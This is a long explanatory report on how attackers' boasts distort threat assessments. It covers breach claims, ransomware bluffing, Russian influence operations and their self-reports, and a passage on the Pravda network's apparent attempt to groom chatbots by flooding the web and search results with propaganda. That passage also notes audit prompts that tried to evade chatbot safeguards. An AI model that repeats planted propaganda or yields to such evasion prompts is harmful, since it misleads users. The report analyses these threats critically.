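# When attackers overclaim: how boasts by hackers, propagandists and jailbreakers distort assessments of AI threats

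## Who claims what, and how a claim reaches a threat assessment

A hacker claimed to hold the personal data of 50 million customers of Europcar, a car-rental company. According to TechRadar's *Europcar denies data breach affecting 50 million customers*, the company looked at a sample of the data and found addresses that did not exist, ZIP codes that did not match and no email addresses from its own database.

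Statements like the hacker's are routine in computer crime and propaganda, and people who misuse AI now make them too. An attacker claim is any statement by a malicious actor about what that actor did, can do or achieved. It becomes an overclaim when it goes beyond the evidence, even if nobody lied. Overclaims matter mostly because they end up in threat assessments, which are judgements of the likelihood and harm of misuse by an actor or of a technology. The people who make those judgements seldom see a break-in themselves and rely on reports of it, often second-hand ones. Ground truth is evidence that does not depend on the claimant's word, such as server logs or Europcar's customer database, and it tends to come late or not at all.

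### Access, skill, scale and effect

An attacker can exaggerate access (what systems or data they reached), skill (what they can do), scale (how many victims, records or attacks) or effect (what changed in the world). A claim can be accurate about some of these and exaggerated about others.

Attackers and their targets can disagree even about access, which looks like the simplest kind of claim to settle. In January 2026 a Telegram account linked to ShinyHunters, a group that steals data and extorts the owners, claimed full access to the internal systems of the security firm Resecurity. The firm replied that the intruders had reached a honeypot filled with synthetic data (SiliconANGLE, *Resecurity denies ShinyHunters breach claim, says attackers hit synthetic honeypot*, 2026). A honeypot is a decoy system built to attract and record attackers. Resecurity also has an interest in which account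 is believed.

Hackers can appear more skilled by claiming ties to a more capable group. Z-Pentest, a group of pro-Russian hacktivists (people who hack for a political cause), has advertised a connection with Sandworm, a hacking unit of Russian military intelligence. *ENISA Threat Landscape 2025* (Boutemeur, Lella and colleagues, 2025), the yearly survey by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, describes the connection as unverified and doubtful. Z-Pentest's usual method doesn't require Sandworm's help. According to *Pro-Russia Hacktivists Conduct Opportunistic Attacks Against US and Global Critical Infrastructure*, a joint advisory by the American agencies FBI, CISA and NSA and their foreign partners, the group's members scan the internet for industrial control screens that anyone can reach remotely, try default or weak passwords, and film themselves changing settings.

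Such a film is decent evidence of access but poor evidence of skill, since a default password may have been enough, and it is hardly evidence of effect. The agencies judge that these groups often misunderstand the processes they interfere with and cannot tell what their changes will do. After leaving, the attackers look up whose equipment it was, and they frequently name the wrong victim. When they boast of switching off a control screen, the plant's own operators may have done it while responding. Victims most commonly report a temporary loss of view, during which staff have to run things by hand.

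A different error of scale occurred in August 2026, after ShinyHunters published files from the American workwear company Carhartt. Troy Hunt runs Have I Been Pwned, a service that tells people whether a breach exposed their email address, and his software counted 24,876,077 different addresses in the files. In *A Cautionary Tale About Data Breach Claims, Verification and Carhartt*, Hunt (2026) describes noticing, with an AI agent's help, that the supposed customers came in nearly equal numbers from 211 countries and that their birth years ran evenly from 1924 to 1992. Some 1,800 of the files held imaginary people generated for a standard database benchmark, which Carhartt had apparently stored next to its real records. After Hunt removed these, along with duplicates and test accounts, about 12.9 million addresses remained, just over half the first count. The group did have real access, and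 Hunt thinks it almost certainly took everything it found, including the benchmark data, and fabricated nothing.

### The audiences for a claim

An attacker talks to whoever can give something in return, and exaggerates what that audience pays for.

Ransomware is malicious software that encrypts a victim's files so that the attacker can sell back the key. Since 2019, many ransomware groups have also threatened to publish stolen data on a leak site, where they name alleged victims. *Deception in Double Extortion Ransomware Attacks* (Meurs, Cartwright and colleagues, 2023) covers 452 attacks reported to the Dutch police or to an incident-response company. When the researchers believed that attackers had taken data, the opening demand averaged about €2.96 million, against €0.47 million in the other cases. Victims also paid more often, 37.5% against 28.9% in the cases the researchers could classify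 with some confidence. Part of the gap may come from criminals stealing data from richer victims. Even so, a criminal who has only encrypted files has an obvious reason to say that he copied them too.

Ransomware groups depend on recruiting affiliates, criminals who carry out the attacks with the group's tools for a share of the ransom. These recruits want income. A group called The Gentlemen advertised that affiliates would keep 90% of the profit, where former market leaders had offered 80%, and posts on its leak site rose from 26 to 179 in one quarter, SecurityBrief UK (2026) reported. A long list of victims on a leak site also helps attract affiliates. Customers want stolen data or hacking tools that work, but they find out whether they do only after paying. Xanthorox AI, a service that writes malicious code for subscribers from $300, is one of the tools whose output often contains serious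 errors and falls short of what the sellers promise, according to *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* (2026), an analysis from the Washington policy institute CSIS.

Funders reward activity they can see. The three American agencies assess that the GRU, Russia's military intelligence service, probably paid for the attack tools of Cyber Army of Russia Reborn, a hacktivist group that documented its exploits in embellished images and videos. By September 2024 the group's administrators were unhappy with their funding, and they helped to found Z-Pentest. Peers and the public offer attention, and Z-Pentest seems to have chosen its speciality to attract it. The group mostly avoids flooding websites with traffic (a denial-of-service attack, or DDoS) and claims intrusions into industrial equipment, which interest the press more. Investors can be an unwitting audience. In *LevelBlue's Ackerman and Kapur warn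 of stock manipulation*, Thaler (2026) reported that two security specialists suspect some people of inventing breaches to move share prices.

Attackers sometimes admit that a threat was for show. *ShinyHunters Says FBI Data Won't Be Leaked When Ultimatum Ends* (Waqas, 2026) reports that the group told a reporter in September 2026 that it had never planned to publish or sell the data it had taken from the FBI, and that its ultimatum was part of a marketing campaign. This explanation is also an attacker's claim, and a convenient one for a group whose deadline was running out.

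When attackers do refrain from exaggerating, it is because they need the next victim to believe the threat. Hunt has reviewed nearly a hundred breaches on ShinyHunters' site and has yet to find one with fabricated data. He reasons that misrepresenting what it stole would be bad for the group's business. A group that does not expect to be around next year lacks that incentive.

### Cheap talk and costly signals

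Economists call a statement cheap talk when it takes no money or effort to make and nobody can hold the speaker to it. If the speaker also gains from being believed, as an extortionist does, a bluffer will say exactly what a real thief says, so the statement should barely change the listener's mind. A costly signal is harder to send when it is false. The textbook example is a university degree, which gives an employer some evidence of ability because less able people find it harder to earn.

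Meurs and colleagues modeled this as a game between a criminal and a victim. The criminal tries to steal data and succeeds with probability *α*. The victim knows *α*, but only the criminal knows whether the theft succeeded. The criminal can then send proof, such as a list of files or a few of the files themselves. Sending it costs *k*<sub>D</sub> if the criminal has the data and a higher amount, *k*<sub>N</sub>, if not. The victim sees any proof that was sent and decides whether to pay. *T* is the damage to the victim's reputation if the data leak, and in this game the victim would pay something for the decryption key anyway.

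If *k*<sub>D</sub> < *T* < *k*<sub>N</sub>, only real thieves send proof, because faking it would cost more than the *T* it could add to the ransom. The victim can therefore believe any proof that arrives. If instead *αT* > *k*<sub>N</sub>, everyone sends proof, so the victim learns nothing from it, still puts the probability of theft at *α*, and adds at most *αT* to the ransom.

In an invented example, publishing the stolen data would do €1 million of damage, and a theft has a one in two chance of succeeding. If a passable fake proof of theft costs €50,000, every criminal whose theft failed sends one, and the threat of publication is worth at most €500,000. If a fake costs €1.2 million, bluffers stay silent and real thieves can ask for nearly the full €1 million. Bluffing therefore lowers the ransoms real thieves can collect, and a policy that makes bluffing more expensive can raise them.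 Using realistic parameters, Meurs and colleagues found that criminals would probably claim theft whether or not it had happened.

Their case files fit the theory reasonably well, though six negotiations can only illustrate it. In four of them, the ransom note claimed or implied that data had been stolen but offered no proof. None of those victims was convinced, and none of their data appeared on a leak site. This doesn't prove that no data was stolen, since police officers told the researchers that some groups publish only large organisations' data. In the other two, the criminals supplied a list of files. One victim paid. The other decided that nothing on the list mattered and refused, and the criminals published the data. Criminals who do have data sometimes offer no proof, partly because it can show victims that the data doesn't matter.

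A list of file names is still fairly easy to provide, because an intruder can copy the list without taking the files. A sample of the data is better evidence, but only while samples are hard to fake. Europcar blamed ChatGPT for the sample it received, which failed basic checks whatever tool produced it. A more careful forger with a language model could do better, and *k*<sub>N</sub> would then fall for everyone. A sample can also be genuine but old. Hunt's *You can't trust hackers and other data breach verification tales* warns that people often pass off records from an earlier breach as new, and that many who do so are repeating a lie somebody told them.

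### From a post to an official estimate

A claim that reaches a threat assessment usually starts as a post on a forum, a leak site or Telegram. News outlets pick it up within hours. In February 2026 an anonymous forum user offered data on 47.3 million people, supposedly taken from Spain's finance ministry, and an anonymous account on X repeated the claim. *El supuesto / posible / se-dice-que / hackeo a Hacienda* (Alvy, 2026) counted around 100 news stories that followed. Their headlines hedged with words like "possible" and "supposed". The ministry told those who asked that it had no record of any attack, and the post disappeared, but most of the stories remained unchanged.

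AI companies attract such posts too. Someone advertised OpenAI login details on BreachForums, a marketplace for stolen data, and the post later disappeared. SecurityWeek said that claims made on the forum often prove false or exaggerated. A group called TeamPCP claimed to be selling about 450 code repositories from the French developer Mistral AI, including material on model training. TechNadu's *TeamPCP Claims Mistral AI Breach* reports that Mistral instead said it had been affected by an attack on TanStack, an outside software supplier. A headline about a "claimed breach" does not show whether an AI developer lost its training code or was affected by someone else's breach, which makes a considerable difference to a threat assessment.

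Trackers then collect leak-site posts in bulk. Some disclose that the posts are unchecked. H-ISAC (2025), an information-sharing body for the health sector, circulates them "as is" and tells its readers that nobody has visited the sites to verify them. Later summaries seldom repeat the caveat. Comparitech's *Ransomware roundup* (2026) put the number of attacks in 2025 at 7,419, of which victims had confirmed 1,173, or about 16%. The rest were claims. Comparitech explains this split clearly, but further down it writes that the group Qilin "stole" 31.2 petabytes. Nearly all of that figure comes from one unconfirmed boast about an American manufacturer, and that boast alone accounts for 95% of the 32.7 petabytes that all the gangs together allegedly took in the year. Trackers sometimes correct their data. Comparitech later removed 0APT, a group with more than 80 listed victims, after many of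 the claims proved impossible to verify.

Reports here often drop the words "the group says". Tech Newsday's *Ransomware attacks jumped more than 50% in 2025, report finds* (2026) rests on a count of claimed victims and a comparison with 2023, but its headline presents the claims as attacks and the two-year rise as a one-year rise. The security firm BlackFog used leak-site data to derive 2,160 "undisclosed attacks" in the first quarter of 2026, alongside 264 disclosed ones, and CIO Dive (2026) reported that companies were keeping the vast majority of attacks secret. Some attacks surely were kept secret, but this reading treats any victim's silence as concealment, so it can't distinguish an invented attack from a hidden one.

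The choice of count changes the trend as well as the total. Comparitech's overall figure rose 32% from 2024 to 2025, while its confirmed figure fell from 1,533 to 1,173, although late confirmations will close some of that gap. *Ransomware Never Stopped* (Paganini, 2026) reports that the tracker Ransomnews, which counts only incidents backed by a victim's disclosure, an official filing or credible press reporting, has found a nearly flat total of roughly 1,400 to 1,550 attacks a year since 2023. Strict counting misses victims who say nothing, so the true trend could lie anywhere between the strict and overall counts.

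Official assessments draw on the same material. *Worldwide Ransomware 2024*, from the US intelligence community's Cyber Threat Intelligence Integration Center (CTIIC), counts "claimed or reported events" as attacks and notes that leak-site and forum data often inflate the reporting. An earlier CTIIC bulletin, *Ransomware Attacks Surge in 2023; Attacks on Healthcare Sector Nearly Double* (2024), lists more thorough tracking by security vendors and more leaks after victims refused to pay among the causes of the surge, though neither is an additional attack.

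The Institute for Security and Technology's *2023 RTF Global Ransomware Incident Map*, produced by a policy task force, found a 73% rise for the same year. The task force used a site that compiles leak-site messages, and CTIIC's collection also leaned heavily on leak sites, but anyone who reads both reports will probably take them for independent measurements that agree. Analysts call it circular reporting when several accounts appear to confirm one another but all go back to one source. It misleads even careful people. Hunt first counted nearly 25 million Carhartt addresses and felt reassured when he found a very similar number on a news site, but both numbers came from the same contaminated files.

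Later reports then distorted his correction too. GajShield's *Carhartt Data Breach Exposes Information of 12.9 Million Accounts* says the criminals mixed in the fake records to inflate the breach, which Hunt considers almost certainly untrue. ThreatCluster's *Carhartt Data Breach Claims of 50M Records Found to Be Exaggerated* (2026) attributes Hunt's own first count to the attackers. The 50 million in its headline looks like the 50 gigabytes in its text with the unit changed.

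### Silent successes and capable boasters

Successful attackers may not publicize their attacks, so exaggerated boasts don't show that attackers are generally less dangerous than they sound. Boutemeur and colleagues note that the operators of ransomware and DDoS attacks often announce them directly, whereas reports of espionage campaigns typically appear between six months and more than four years late. Hacktivists account for almost 80% of the 4,875 incidents in their survey, many of them sourced to the groups' own Telegram posts. Even for the two most disruptive of the busiest groups, only about 1.5% of attacks demonstrably slowed or interrupted a website. Espionage makes up 7.2% of the recorded activity, but some of the espionage from the survey year has yet to be made public.

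Successful extortion also leaves few traces. CTIIC's *Worldwide Ransomware Activity Oct 2022–Sep 2023* draws on 10,500 events that criminals claimed, typically after a victim had refused to pay. A victim who pays promptly may never appear on a leak site, so the lists omit some of the most profitable attacks. They also include attacks that never happened. Omissions and false claims have opposite effects on the total, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel out. Analysts need a separate method for deciding how far to discount a claim and for grading the people who make it, as intelligence services do.

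A false boast also doesn't show that its author is weak. In the same advisory, the American agencies write that pro-Russian hacktivists regularly make false or exaggerated claims and that these groups have deliberately caused real damage, though so far no injuries. Cyber Army of Russia Reborn was probably created with support from GRU unit 74455, known as Sandworm. An analyst quoted by Waldman thinks the exaggeration is intentional and meant to undermine public faith in the security of infrastructure. Someone who disproves one of the group's boasts learns something about that attack but very little about what unit 74455 can do.

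## Doppelganger: a propaganda contractor's reports to the Kremlin

The Social Design Agency (SDA) is a Russian public-relations and IT firm that runs influence operations, which are covert, organised attempts to sway a population's opinions. It works for the Russian Presidential Administration, President Putin's office, and privately reports its successes to it. Hackers have stolen several batches of SDA's files, so outsiders can compare what the firm told its client with what other people measured.

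SDA's best-known campaign began in 2022. Western researchers call it Doppelganger, after the German word for a double, because it filled copies of real news websites with pro-Russian articles. *Influence by Design* (Bouchaud, Lesplingart and Atanasova, 2025) traced how SDA's material reached Facebook. In late December 2023, for instance, SDA's staff wrote a brief for a French audience. It cited a French magazine's figure of more than 2,000 children sleeping on the streets, and concluded that France was supporting Ukraine to serve American interests while neglecting problems at home. By 7 January, Facebook was showing the first of five ads based on the brief, illustrated with SDA's cartoons. Together they reached over 180,000 French users. Many other Doppelganger ads linked to one of the propaganda sites.

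### The leaked files

In 2024 an anonymous source gave more than 3,000 internal files to journalists, including reporters at the *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and Delfi Estonia, and told them that SDA had been hacked. The files include 452 cartoons, 624 planning documents and 480 screenshots of the page where advertisers manage their Facebook ads.

Bouchaud and colleagues are confident that the files are authentic. Most still had their metadata, such as creation dates, and the names, places and dates fit what other investigators had found about SDA. Some files were still publicly accessible on Yandex Drive, a Russian storage service, when the researchers wrote.

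The cartoons provide a stronger check, because the research group AI Forensics had been collecting Doppelganger's Facebook ads independently. The group found 76 of SDA's cartoons in 360 of these ads, using a fingerprinting method that recognises a picture even after someone has added a border. About two thirds of the matched cartoons ran within a week of the date on SDA's file, and three ran on the same day. A forger could have copied and backdated those 76, but would also have had to invent more than 370 other cartoons and all the planning documents.

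Even genuine documents can contain false statements, and SDA wrote many of these files for the people who pay it. They are good evidence of what SDA planned and told its client, but not of what happened to public opinion. Outsiders also don't know what the hacker left out. The Facebook screenshots are more reliable because Meta, Facebook's owner, produced the numbers in them.

### Claimed influence and measured traffic

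SDA took credit for the gains that right-wing parties made in the European elections of June 2024. It also set targets for shifting American opinion polls. Thomas Rid, who studies disinformation at Johns Hopkins University, compared such ambitions with traffic figures in *Foreign Affairs* in September 2024. From November 2023 to August 2024, roughly 700 fake sites drew about 800,000 views, or about 1,100 each. The sites aimed at Americans received fewer than 180,000 clicks.

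This could have had little effect on an election. If all 800,000 views had come from different German voters, and one in a hundred of them had changed their vote as a result, that would have been 8,000 of the about 40 million votes cast, or 0.02%. The audience was actually spread over several countries, and some of the visitors were probably researchers.

The Facebook ads did somewhat better. According to the leaked screenshots, they appeared at least 15.2 million times between May and July 2022 and produced at least 74,000 clicks. They cost at least $48,000, or about 65 cents a click.

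In its summary, *Influence by Design* estimates that the ads drew over 123,000 clicks in the EU after the EU sanctioned SDA in July 2023. Meta's public ad library doesn't record clicks, so the researchers multiplied the audience of later ads by 0.57%, the average click rate in the 2022 screenshots. Later in the report, the same method gives about 192,000 clicks. Both figures assume that people clicked at the same rate in 2024 as in 2022, and the stated margin of error (a standard deviation of 3,600 clicks) doesn't cover the possibility that they didn't. Still, the true number would have to be many times higher than even the larger estimate to suggest a mass readership.

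### What site views leave out

People can see a cartoon in their Facebook feed without clicking on anything. Bouchaud and colleagues estimate that Meta earned about $331,000 from Doppelganger's ads in the EU between August 2023 and October 2024, assuming it charged $3.22 per thousand accounts reached. These figures imply a total audience of around 100 million, counting each person once for every ad they saw. Most presumably scrolled past, but the number of site visits leaves out anyone who looked at an ad without clicking.

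SDA was also moving away from links. In June 2024, staff discussed replacing the cloned sites with pictures that didn't link to anything, such as photos of Western celebrities, and making the political message subtler. Fewer clicks after that date could just mean that SDA had stopped seeking them.

A fake newspaper's traffic also doesn't include comments and reposts on social media. Researchers at Cardiff University describe large batches of disposable automated accounts that attached Doppelganger's material to trending stories and hashtags. On X, according to the German research group CeMAS, one set of accounts typically published new posts and another set amplified them. However, automated accounts can inflate their own figures by reposting one another.

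An analyst at Hybrid CoE, a centre in Helsinki that advises EU and NATO governments, told reporters that the effects of SDA's work may take years to become fully visible. This could be true, since repeated exposure might wear down trust without changing anyone's vote this year. But no present measurement could contradict this prediction, so it is a better reason to keep monitoring than to estimate the harm as high.

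### Pushing what was already moving

SDA looked for grievances that people already had. In its briefs for Germany, it blamed sanctions for the loss of cheap energy, complained that aid to Ukraine had emptied the army's stores, and cited real German news articles. This is sensible propaganda, but it is almost impossible to tell how much effect it had, because people already held these grievances.

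Polls can't separate a campaign's effect from the change in opinion that would have happened without it. If an operator picks issues on which opinion is already shifting in the desired direction, the polls will look encouraging even if the campaign has no effect. For example, if a party is already on its way from 15% to 19% and a contractor promises to get it to 18%, the contractor can report that it beat the target.

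Separating the two parts takes a comparison group. More polling would not help, because every poll contains both. An advertiser can show its ads in a randomly chosen half of a country's towns and compare opinion there with opinion in the rest. A propaganda contractor has little reason to try this, because if the effect were near zero, the people who set its budget would find out. Its opponents can make the same mistake when they see a campaign for a party, then see the party gain support, and conclude that the campaign worked.

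AI developers also encounter this pattern. In June 2026, OpenAI described a Chinese operation that campaigned against data centre construction in the United States by playing on existing worries about energy prices. The company found no meaningful spread beyond the operation's own accounts. If it had looked only at whether Americans were turning against data centres, it could have concluded that the operation was working.

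### Exposure as a measure of success

SDA could count its press coverage more easily than the people it persuaded. Minutes from June 2023 show that the agency assigned Doppelganger to its monitoring team. By September the team was collecting mentions of the campaign in foreign media and choosing the most significant for a report showcasing SDA's work. SDA logged 163 Western news stories as evidence of its "destructive impact" and presented the coverage to its funders as a success.

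SDA also used fact-checkers' work in the same calculation. An internal note began with Meta's figures, which showed that Facebook had detected more than 40 million misleading posts in European countries in the first half of 2023. Meta had not said how many of these were SDA's. To estimate this, SDA's staff chose one fact-checking organisation in each of France, Germany, Italy and Spain, went through its posts from January to September, and calculated the share that dealt with SDA's material. They concluded that the project was succeeding in France and Germany and recommended expanding it in Italy and Spain.

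That share measures fact-checkers' attention. They choose claims to check partly because the claims look important or foreign. A fake that 2,000 people saw counts as much as one that 2 million saw. If a fact-checking organisation starts concentrating on Russian disinformation, SDA's apparent penetration rises even if no more voters have seen its work.

SDA publishes a fake, researchers expose it, newspapers report the exposure, and SDA sends the clippings to the Presidential Administration as a reason to pay for more. *Putin's "Doppelgängers"* (Lyndell, 2026), an investigation based on hacked correspondence, describes one folder of clippings meant for the Administration. It held both reposts and debunkings of a false story that Ukraine's president, Zelensky, had acquired a yacht. The Republican congresswoman Marjorie Taylor Greene reposted the story, and JD Vance, then a senator, alluded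 to it on a podcast.

The folder shows that SDA wanted credit for the yacht story, but that alone doesn't prove SDA invented it. The English version appeared on a fake news site founded by a former American marine who lives in Russia. A contractor that collects clippings has an incentive to include successes it only contributed to or had nothing to do with.

A meme that Elon Musk shared on X raises the same problem. According to the news site FinChannel, SDA took credit in its records for the meme, which mocked Zelensky and drew 86,000 reshares. Anyone who repeats as fact that Musk shared a Russian state agency's meme is using the contractor's boast as evidence against the contractor. To support the claim, someone would need to find a copy in SDA's files dated before the meme first appeared online, much as Bouchaud and colleagues compared the dates of cartoons and ads. Even then, the 86,000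 reshares would mostly reflect the size of Musk's following.

Exposure has also hurt SDA. At the June 2024 meeting, a staff member complained that political advertising on Facebook had become impossible in Germany, while "loopholes" remained in France, Italy and Poland. The monitoring team probably read Western reports partly to learn which of SDA's tricks investigators had discovered. Not publishing would therefore have had drawbacks too. Reporting the size of the audience along with the fakes at least gives the contractor less to boast about.

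### Was the Kremlin fooled?

On Rid's reading, SDA was better at deceiving its paymasters than at deceiving Western voters, and anxious coverage in the West helped it. Pamment and Tsurtsumia (2025), in *Beyond Operation Doppelgänger*, a study of the leaked files from Lund University, accept a good part of this. They find that some Western analyses overestimated the campaign's impact. Countermeasures did not have the intended effects either, and SDA managed to use them to strengthen its own position. (The publisher's summary drops the words "some Western analyses" and has the impact simply overestimated, so hedges can disappear from careful work as well.)

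The two accounts differ in how they assess the agency. Pamment and Tsurtsumia set out to assess SDA's capabilities, and they treat it as a capable part of a long-term, state-backed information war. A capable agency can still run a weak campaign. In April 2024, weeks after the United States had sanctioned the agency, Facebook showed two ads with day-old SDA cartoons to about 20,000 French users. An organisation that can respond to the news overnight and keep buying ads under sanctions may do more damage with a better idea for a campaign.

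It is also unclear whether the Kremlin was deceived. In one message from a later leak, the writer says a goal of this kind of work is to help Russia "maintain the image of a superpower", and argues that the more influence campaigns Russia takes part in, the stronger this image becomes. If the Kremlin is paying for that image, a front-page story about Russian meddling is what it wants, and press clippings are an honest measure of what the contractor delivered. But the message may be a sales pitch by someone who had only clippings to offer.

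Events after 2024 count somewhat against the idea that SDA had duped its client. SDA stayed in business even though Rid had by then published the low traffic figures in a well-known American journal. An official named Sofia Zakharova demanded that SDA's head, Ilya Gambashidze, explain the leak. In the question that reporters have published, she asked why anyone had taken notes at closed meetings. The administration seems to have worried less about SDA's poor results than about its lax secrecy, or perhaps it had its own superiors to impress.

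The evidence supports Rid's view of the cloned sites' effects and the Lund researchers' view of the agency. Someone estimating the threat from SDA should put little weight on its claims about elections and more on its funding, speed and persistence.

### Staged vandalism

The newer leak allows a different test of SDA's reports because it covers events in the street. *Leaked Russian Docs Reveal 'Cognitive Strikes' on the West* (Laine, Vunš and Lozovsky, 2026) describes several dozen files that Delfi Estonia obtained and shared with other outlets. The files include internal reports and screenshots of chats between SDA's staff and officials.

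One file is a report on "Operation Pig's Head". In September 2025, somebody left severed pig heads marked "Macron" outside nine mosques and cultural centres in and around Paris. According to the file, six operatives arrived on 7 September, scouted the sites on the 8th, delivered the heads the following night and left the country. The file also contains previously unpublished photographs of the heads before delivery. A Serbian court later convicted three men and found that Russian intelligence had directed them.

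So the vandalism happened, and whoever compiled the file had inside knowledge. It is unclear who was in charge. The court named Russian intelligence, while the files point to SDA and the Presidential Administration. Many of the files have no clear author. SDA may have run the operation, shared responsibility for it, or written it up for others.

As before, the claims of effect in these files have little support. The report on the pig heads ends with a long list of news articles and says the operation "received wide coverage in world media outlets". A chat participant using the pseudonym Edward Bernays, after a pioneer of propaganda, told Zakharova that an attack with green paint on Paris synagogues had "made the front pages of the global media". The same person sent her a link about hundreds of German cars with foam in their exhaust pipes and wrote that the broadcaster Deutsche Welle "is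 writing about us". Neither message shows that Muslims and Jews in Paris came to hate each other more, or that German voters turned against the Green Party, which the car stickers were meant to incriminate.

The files also claim more than 86 million views for a false story about a Dubai apartment that Zelensky had supposedly bought for his mother, and over ten million for one about Armenia's prime minister and a villa in Marseille. The first figure is more than a hundred times the number of visits to about 700 Doppelganger sites over ten months, though social media views and site visits measure different things. The 86 million could also include people who saw a debunking, so the figure is of little use without an explanation of how it was calculated.

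In one exchange, reporters could compare a forecast with its outcome. Zakharova wrote that "major Israeli media outlets" had provisionally agreed to carry experts put forward by a retired American general, and gave the plan a 90% chance of success. The reporters found an interview with the general on a regional Israeli radio station, which the Russian state agency TASS then quoted. The general told them he did not remember the interview and had no formal relationship with any Russian entity.

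Other plans seem to have come to nothing, including one to desecrate a statue of Charles de Gaulle in the name of Ukrainian nationalists and another to float 30 sex dolls down the Seine. SDA's plans are therefore a poor guide to what it carries out. That includes its projects for 2026, among them websites meant to feed AI chatbots, which the Pravda network also aims to do.

### The Breakout Scale

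Analysts who distrust an operator's figures and can't measure opinion can still track how far a falsehood spread. The Breakout Scale, which Ben Nimmo proposed at the Brookings Institution in 2020, uses this spread to sort influence operations into six categories. In Category 1, the material stays on one platform and nobody outside the operation picks it up. Category 2 covers operations that either appear on several platforms without spreading or spread on only one. Category 3 operations reach real audiences on several platforms. An operation enters Category 4 when mainstream media repeat its claims and Category 5 when celebrities or politicians do. Category 6 is for operations that lead to a policy change or other concrete action, or that carry a risk of violence.

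The scale relies on evidence that outsiders can check, but it measures spread, not persuasion, and a single lucky success can raise a campaign's rating. If the yacht story was SDA's work, Vance's remark would be enough to put the campaign in Category 5, however few people visited the cloned newspapers.

Nimmo later joined OpenAI, whose reports apply the scale to operations that used ChatGPT. The company's first five cases all scored 2 or lower, according to Dark Reading's *OpenAI Disrupts 5 AI-Powered, State-Backed Influence Ops* (2024). Low ratings have remained common. OpenAI gave a Category 1 rating to a network that falsely claimed that ChatGPT users' data had been compromised. Another operation had an X account with 17,000 followers, but the account's history suggested that the operators had taken it over from somebody else. OpenAI put the public part of that operation at the low end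 of Category 2 and said it lacked the evidence to rate the covert part.

Two Russian operations in 2026 scored higher. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) covers accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed expert community based in Israel. OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the institute's website and found that 34 were copied from elsewhere. Most of the operation's social media posts got few views, but its Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each. OpenAI placed the operation at the lower end of Category 3 and thought its audience mattered less than its infrastructure, which the operators could expand later.

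The first Category 5 operation that OpenAI disrupted came in October, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026). OpenAI calls it Dark Clark. Its operators ran a front called the Social Research Center in Latin America, mostly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. They used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports to an unknown superior, claiming among other things to have sent a fake official email.

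OpenAI was thus reading much the same kind of document as the journalists who had SDA's files. Chinese operators have also used ChatGPT to write and polish their work reports, according to OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026). An AI developer sees these drafts as its users write them, so it can be confident that the operators made the claims, but it needs outside evidence to learn whether they are true. Some was available for Dark Clark. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that at least some of the fakes spread widely enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials.

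Each rating applies to a whole operation, so the move from Category 2 in 2024 to Category 5 in 2026 does not measure what AI adds. Much of the Social Research Center's published material was original research by local employees, who apparently did not know they were working for Russians. The operators did use ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, but in most cases OpenAI did not see them using it for campaign content. OpenAI said the operation closely resembled operations from before AI, with AI making some of the work easier.

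How successful an Iranian operation in the same report appears depends on the measure used. Its operators used seven invented journalists to place nearly 100 articles in about a dozen outlets, one of which had almost 2 million Facebook followers. Their social media comments attracted hardly any likes or replies. In a report to a superior in Tehran, the operators could lead with the 2 million followers, though nobody has shown how many of them read an article. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that generative AI can increase the quantity and quality of such campaigns, but considers their influence on public opinion an open question.

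## The Pravda network: the claim to have changed what chatbots say

On 27 January 2025 John Mark Dougan, an American fugitive who makes propaganda in Moscow, told a round table there that by pushing Russian narratives "we can actually change worldwide AI". Less than six weeks later NewsGuard, a company that tracks false news stories, reported that ten leading chatbots had repeated Russian falsehoods in a third of their answers. NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025) describes the result as "validating Dougan's promise".

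Dougan was making a forecast, and at the same meeting he complained that there were no good AI models yet for amplifying Russian news, because developers had trained them all on Western media. NewsGuard connects him to the websites it tested only through shared stories and a similar method. So the claim that the plan had worked came mainly from an opponent of Russian propaganda.

### Websites with hardly any readers

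The Pravda network consists of about 150 websites that copy material from Russian state media, officials and pro-Kremlin influencers and translate it in bulk. They publish no original articles. About 70 of the sites target Europe, in languages including English and Irish, and about 40 publish in Russian for particular cities and regions of Ukraine. The French government agency Viginum exposed the network in February 2024 and traced it to TigerWeb, an IT company in occupied Crimea.

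Few people visit the Pravda network's sites. One of the English-language ones averaged 955 visitors a month, and the network's 67 Telegram channels averaged 43 followers. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, concluded in February 2025 that the network was probably writing for machines rather than people. It called the tactic LLM grooming, which means planting text online so that large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots, will repeat it. The low readership fits that theory, but it would also fit a contractor paid by the article or a propaganda campaign that failed.

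The nonprofit estimated from a sample that the network publishes 3.6 million articles a year, and suspected that these articles were flooding training data. NewsGuard wrote that the 3.6 million articles "are now incorporated in the outputs of Western AI systems", although nobody had measured whether they were. The chatbots in NewsGuard's test cited 92 different articles from the network.

### Training data and live search

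Text on a website can reach a chatbot's answer in two ways. Developers train models on huge collections of web pages, usually after filtering out duplicates and junk, and the model retains some of what the pages contained. Anything published after the collection closes has no effect in this way until the developer trains another model. Many chatbots can also query a search engine while answering and draw on some of the results, so a page can influence an answer soon after it is published if it ranks high enough.

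A developer who finds a propaganda site among a chatbot's search results can block it immediately. Removing the site's influence from a trained model is much harder and may require retraining. Planted training data would also affect answers the chatbot gives without searching. Wikipedia pages can carry propaganda by both routes, because developers train models on Wikipedia and let chatbots search it. *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), found links to Pravda sites among Wikipedia's sources.

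NewsGuard's clearest examples involve search. One chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February 2025 for a false story that Ukrainian fighters had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. NewsGuard published its report two weeks later, on 6 March, so the article can't have been in the chatbot's training data.

### Two audits with different results

NewsGuard chose 15 false stories that the network had spread and asked each chatbot about each story in three ways. It asked neutrally whether the story was true (the "innocent" prompt), asked for details as if the story were true (the "leading" prompt), and tried to get the chatbot to produce misinformation, sometimes by including instructions for evading its safeguards (the "malign" prompt). Of the 450 answers, 33.55% repeated the falsehood, 48.22% refuted it and 18.22% did neither.

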